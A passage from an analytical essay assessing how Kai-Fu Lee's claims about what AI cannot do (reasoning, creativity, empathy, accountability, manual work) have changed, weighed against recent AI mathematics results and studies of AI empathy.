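He also seems to have become less absolute. Oleck's *Remember Elon Musk's Scary Warning Against AI?* reports that he told the American broadcaster PBS in September 2018 that AI would never be capable of creativity or empathy. By March 2023, in Sinovation Ventures' account, he described these as abilities that nobody had yet cracked. In August 2026, at a Peking University event for his new book, he said AI did "not yet" have a right brain, according to a report from The Paper republished as 东方财富网's *李开复：AI时代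 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026). But an English account of the same event, Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), says AI has no right brain at all. Both the "never" of 2018 and the "not yet" of 2026 are journalists' paraphrases, so Lee's exact words are uncertain.

### Reasoning

In 2020 and 2021, Lee listed reasoning among the abilities AI lacked, but he had dropped the claim by early 2025. In the People's Daily interview he said models could "make deductions" and solve very difficult problems in mathematics and physics "without ever having been taught to do so specifically". That slightly overstates it, because developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics. Lee has also dropped his 2021 claim that AI lacked strategic thinking. Ganglani reports that in December 2026 he named analytical work, brainstorming and strategy among the "left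 brain things" most at risk from AI.

The evidence supports his change of mind. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A long proof tests deduction severely because one false step can ruin it, and nobody could have taught a model the solution to an open problem.

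### The argument about creativity

In his 2018 Edge essay, Lee suggested that creating might be the reason people exist. His examples of creation included curing diseases, writing films and "doing a brilliant job in marketing". By early 2025 his claim was much narrower. He told the People's Daily that people were still needed for "truly breakthrough innovation", meaning brand new concepts, because "AI learns from data". He admitted that few people do such work.

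In August 2026 he gave three examples, the iPhone, reusable rockets and ChatGPT. AI models could not have led anyone to them, he said, because no data showed that they were worth trying. His argument has four steps:

1. A model learns from data.
2. It can therefore attempt only what its data suggest is worth trying.
3. Before these three products existed, no data suggested that they were worth trying.
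4. So AI could not have produced them.

The third step is doubtful. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had measured how language models improve with scale and had sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years. The DC-X, an experimental American rocket, took off and landed upright in the 1990s. Nobody had evidence that these products would succeed, including the people who built them. So a lack of data cannot by itself explain why a person could make the bet and a machine could not.

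The second step can be read broadly, as the claim that a model cannot have ideas that go beyond its data, or narrowly, as the claim that it cannot judge which untried product deserves years of work and a great deal of money. Recent mathematics is good evidence about the broad claim.

### New ideas in the proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated work on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. "NP-hard" means, roughly, that no fast algorithm is likely to exist. Proofs in this area often rely on a code that writes out a possible solution with so much redundancy that a test can detect a false one by reading only a few symbols.

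Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture for years. That night she texted her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code differed from the "long code" and "short code" that researchers already knew. Aaronson (2026) published her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. In them she also complains that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. This was a first reaction, but few people were better placed to judge whether the code was new.

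A code that nobody had written down could not have been in the training data, so this example alone refutes the broad claim. Other results in the release also count against it. OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices used what Aaronson calls "a completely different approach" from earlier record-holders. The AI also proved the opposite of what most researchers expected on a question about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007. A system that tried only the ideas that looked promising from the literature would have been more likely to miss that result.

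The AI also did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general statement, and a machine might find one by trying many candidates. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 per cent. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

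Someone who shares Lee's doubts can reply that the AI only recombined old ideas. That reply fits one of the year's best-known results, a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found it in May, and Quanta Magazine (2026) called it innovative because it drew on a distant branch of mathematics. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called it a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions. But he said the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

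Human mathematicians also recombine known ideas, so if recombination does not count as creativity, most published mathematics is not creative either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and reuse them constantly. He found his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, which he called "deeply creative", to problems that "could not be farther apart". In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) jokingly makes the same point when he says that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

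### Bets on new products

The proofs do not test Lee's narrow claim. People chose about 4,000 problems, and the model solved 372 of them. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost the same, the total was at most about $4 million, and a wrong proof did little harm because someone could check it and discard it. A phone company cannot launch thousands of phones and keep the ones that sell, because it has to choose one and spend years on it before customers decide whether to buy it.

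Standard creativity tests are no closer to Lee's examples. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people. One test asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible, and software scores the differences. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants, on average, beat every model. That matches Lee's view that the human advantage now belongs to relatively few people. However, the models were already old by 2026, and listing unrelated words is a very different task from inventing a phone.

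### Could AI have discovered relativity?

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more careful version of Lee's argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction works out a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

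His main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, so there was very little data to generalise from. Einstein relied on thought experiments about what a person would physically feel. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived their consequences, but he thinks it could not have come up with the assumptions itself.

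The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not refute him, because although the model invented a new code, a person had already stated what there was to prove. An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues supports Zahavy. They gave an AI model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data but never found the single law behind it, and produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Still, "structurally incapable" is a strong conclusion to draw largely from one episode in the history of physics.

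Hassabis proposed a direct test in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, calls this the Einstein Test. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes another version, which limits the model to knowledge from before 1901 and requires it to produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

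The choice of date matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which became the starting point of general relativity. A model trained on text up to 1911 could therefore learn these ideas from its training data and would only have to work out the rest. In the 1901 version, neither idea would be in the training data.

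Small teams have tried similar tests, with little success so far. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that physicists of the time could have observed. When he asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of the photon, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers failed.

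Those failures say little about what larger models could do. Hla's related model *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion weights, or parameters, and learned from about 40 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (3.29 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^10) ≈ 8 × 10^20

That is less than half of what GPT-2 needed and about 1/25,000 of what GPT-4 needed. A fair test would need far more computing power, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to make good use of it.

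Collections of old text can also include later material. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1931, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly because archives contain misdated documents. So even if a model passed the test, the result would need careful checking. *Introducing talkie*, which describes a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind, suggests testing whether such models can also come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 and the photocopying process patented in 1942. These are closer to Lee's examples than relativity is, because someone had to decide that they were worth building.

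### Empathy

Lee's case for human empathy has changed less. He told the People's Daily that "AI doesn't have emotion, AI doesn't connect with people", and expected doctors to become compassionate caregivers while AI worked out the treatment. In August 2026 he added nurses, teachers, tour guides and people who sell to large clients, and thought customers would feel for a long time that such work should happen face to face.

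Lee's claim about empathy combines three claims: that AI does not feel empathy, that it cannot express empathy well, and that people will not accept empathy from a machine. There is no agreed test for whether AI feels empathy. A model that says it is sorry has learned from many people who said the same, so its words are poor evidence of feeling.

A 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues had already cast doubt on the second claim. They took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals, who were not told who had written each answer, preferred ChatGPT's in 79 per cent of evaluations. They rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against 5 per cent of the doctors'. The comparison favoured ChatGPT, since the doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote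 about 200.

Later research found much the same. In a 2025 review by Alastair Howcroft and colleagues, 13 of 15 studies comparing chatbots with health professionals favoured the chatbots on empathy. The pooled advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. But these studies used written replies, and most of the people judging them were not the patients.

Lee's claim about acceptance has better support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. Because AI wrote the replies under both labels, the quality of the writing cannot explain the difference. Ratings of the human-labelled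 replies fell if participants suspected that AI had helped write them. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

People do not always prefer human replies. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including those from trained crisis workers. This held even when participants knew which replies came from AI. The two findings are compatible, since a much better reply can make up for people's dislike of the AI label. The studies also differed in that Ovsyannikova's participants judged replies to other people's troubles, while Rubin's received replies to their own.

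Lee's claim that patients will tell a trusted person things they would not tell an AI has weaker support. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, an on-screen character interviewed people about their health. Those who believed a computer controlled the character reported less fear of disclosing personal matters than those who believed a human did. People may find it easier to disclose such matters to a machine even if they want comfort from a person.

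### Accountability

Lee did not include accountability in the lists of missing abilities he gave in 2020, 2021 and 2023. He raised it at an investment fair in September 2026, according to IT之家's *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任* (2026). He said AI agents could help managers spot risks, organise evidence and make better decisions, but people still had to make the final judgement and bear responsibility for it. In December he called AI's inability to bear responsibility its "fatal flaw", asking, "What are you going to do? Unplug the machine or remove the software?"

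A more capable model would not solve the problem Lee's question raises. A manager who makes a disastrous decision can lose a job, a professional licence, money or even liberty, but software has none of these to lose, however good its decisions are. Accountability in this sense depends on law and on whom people are willing to trust.

Courts already look for a person or company to hold responsible for what software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong fare advice from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Legislators could make an AI legally responsible, since they already treat companies as legal persons even though a company, like an AI, cannot go to prison. But a company has assets that a court can seize, so a legally responsible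 AI would need its own money or insurance.

Lee's solution is to have a person direct the AI workers and answer to the board and shareholders for what they do. He calls this "the most important job category in the company", though it may not employ many people. If one person answered for the 10,000 AI workers that he invites companies to imagine, and each AI worker made one important decision a day, that person would have less than three seconds to review each decision in an eight-hour day. The company would have someone to hold responsible, but human judgement would play little part in the decisions.

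### Physical work

Lee's advice on manual jobs depends on whether the work is "closed" or "open". Factory assembly line work is closed because the same steps recur in the same place, while plumbing is open because every home has different pipes and faults. He expects open manual work to remain relatively hard for AI to replace for five to ten years, until about 2031 to 2036.

Lee gives a time limit because his reasons are temporary. Robots lag behind AI models, and there is little data to train them on. Language models learned from existing text, but no comparable record exists of manual work such as repairing pipes. Companies can create one, though, by filming tradespeople or letting robots practise.

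Lee may also now expect AI to disrupt physical work sooner than he once did. In the 60 Minutes interview of January 2019, he expected it to disrupt driving jobs in 15 to 25 years, or from about 2034 to 2044. He now expects plumbers, whose work is far less uniform than driving, to be relatively safe for only five to ten years.
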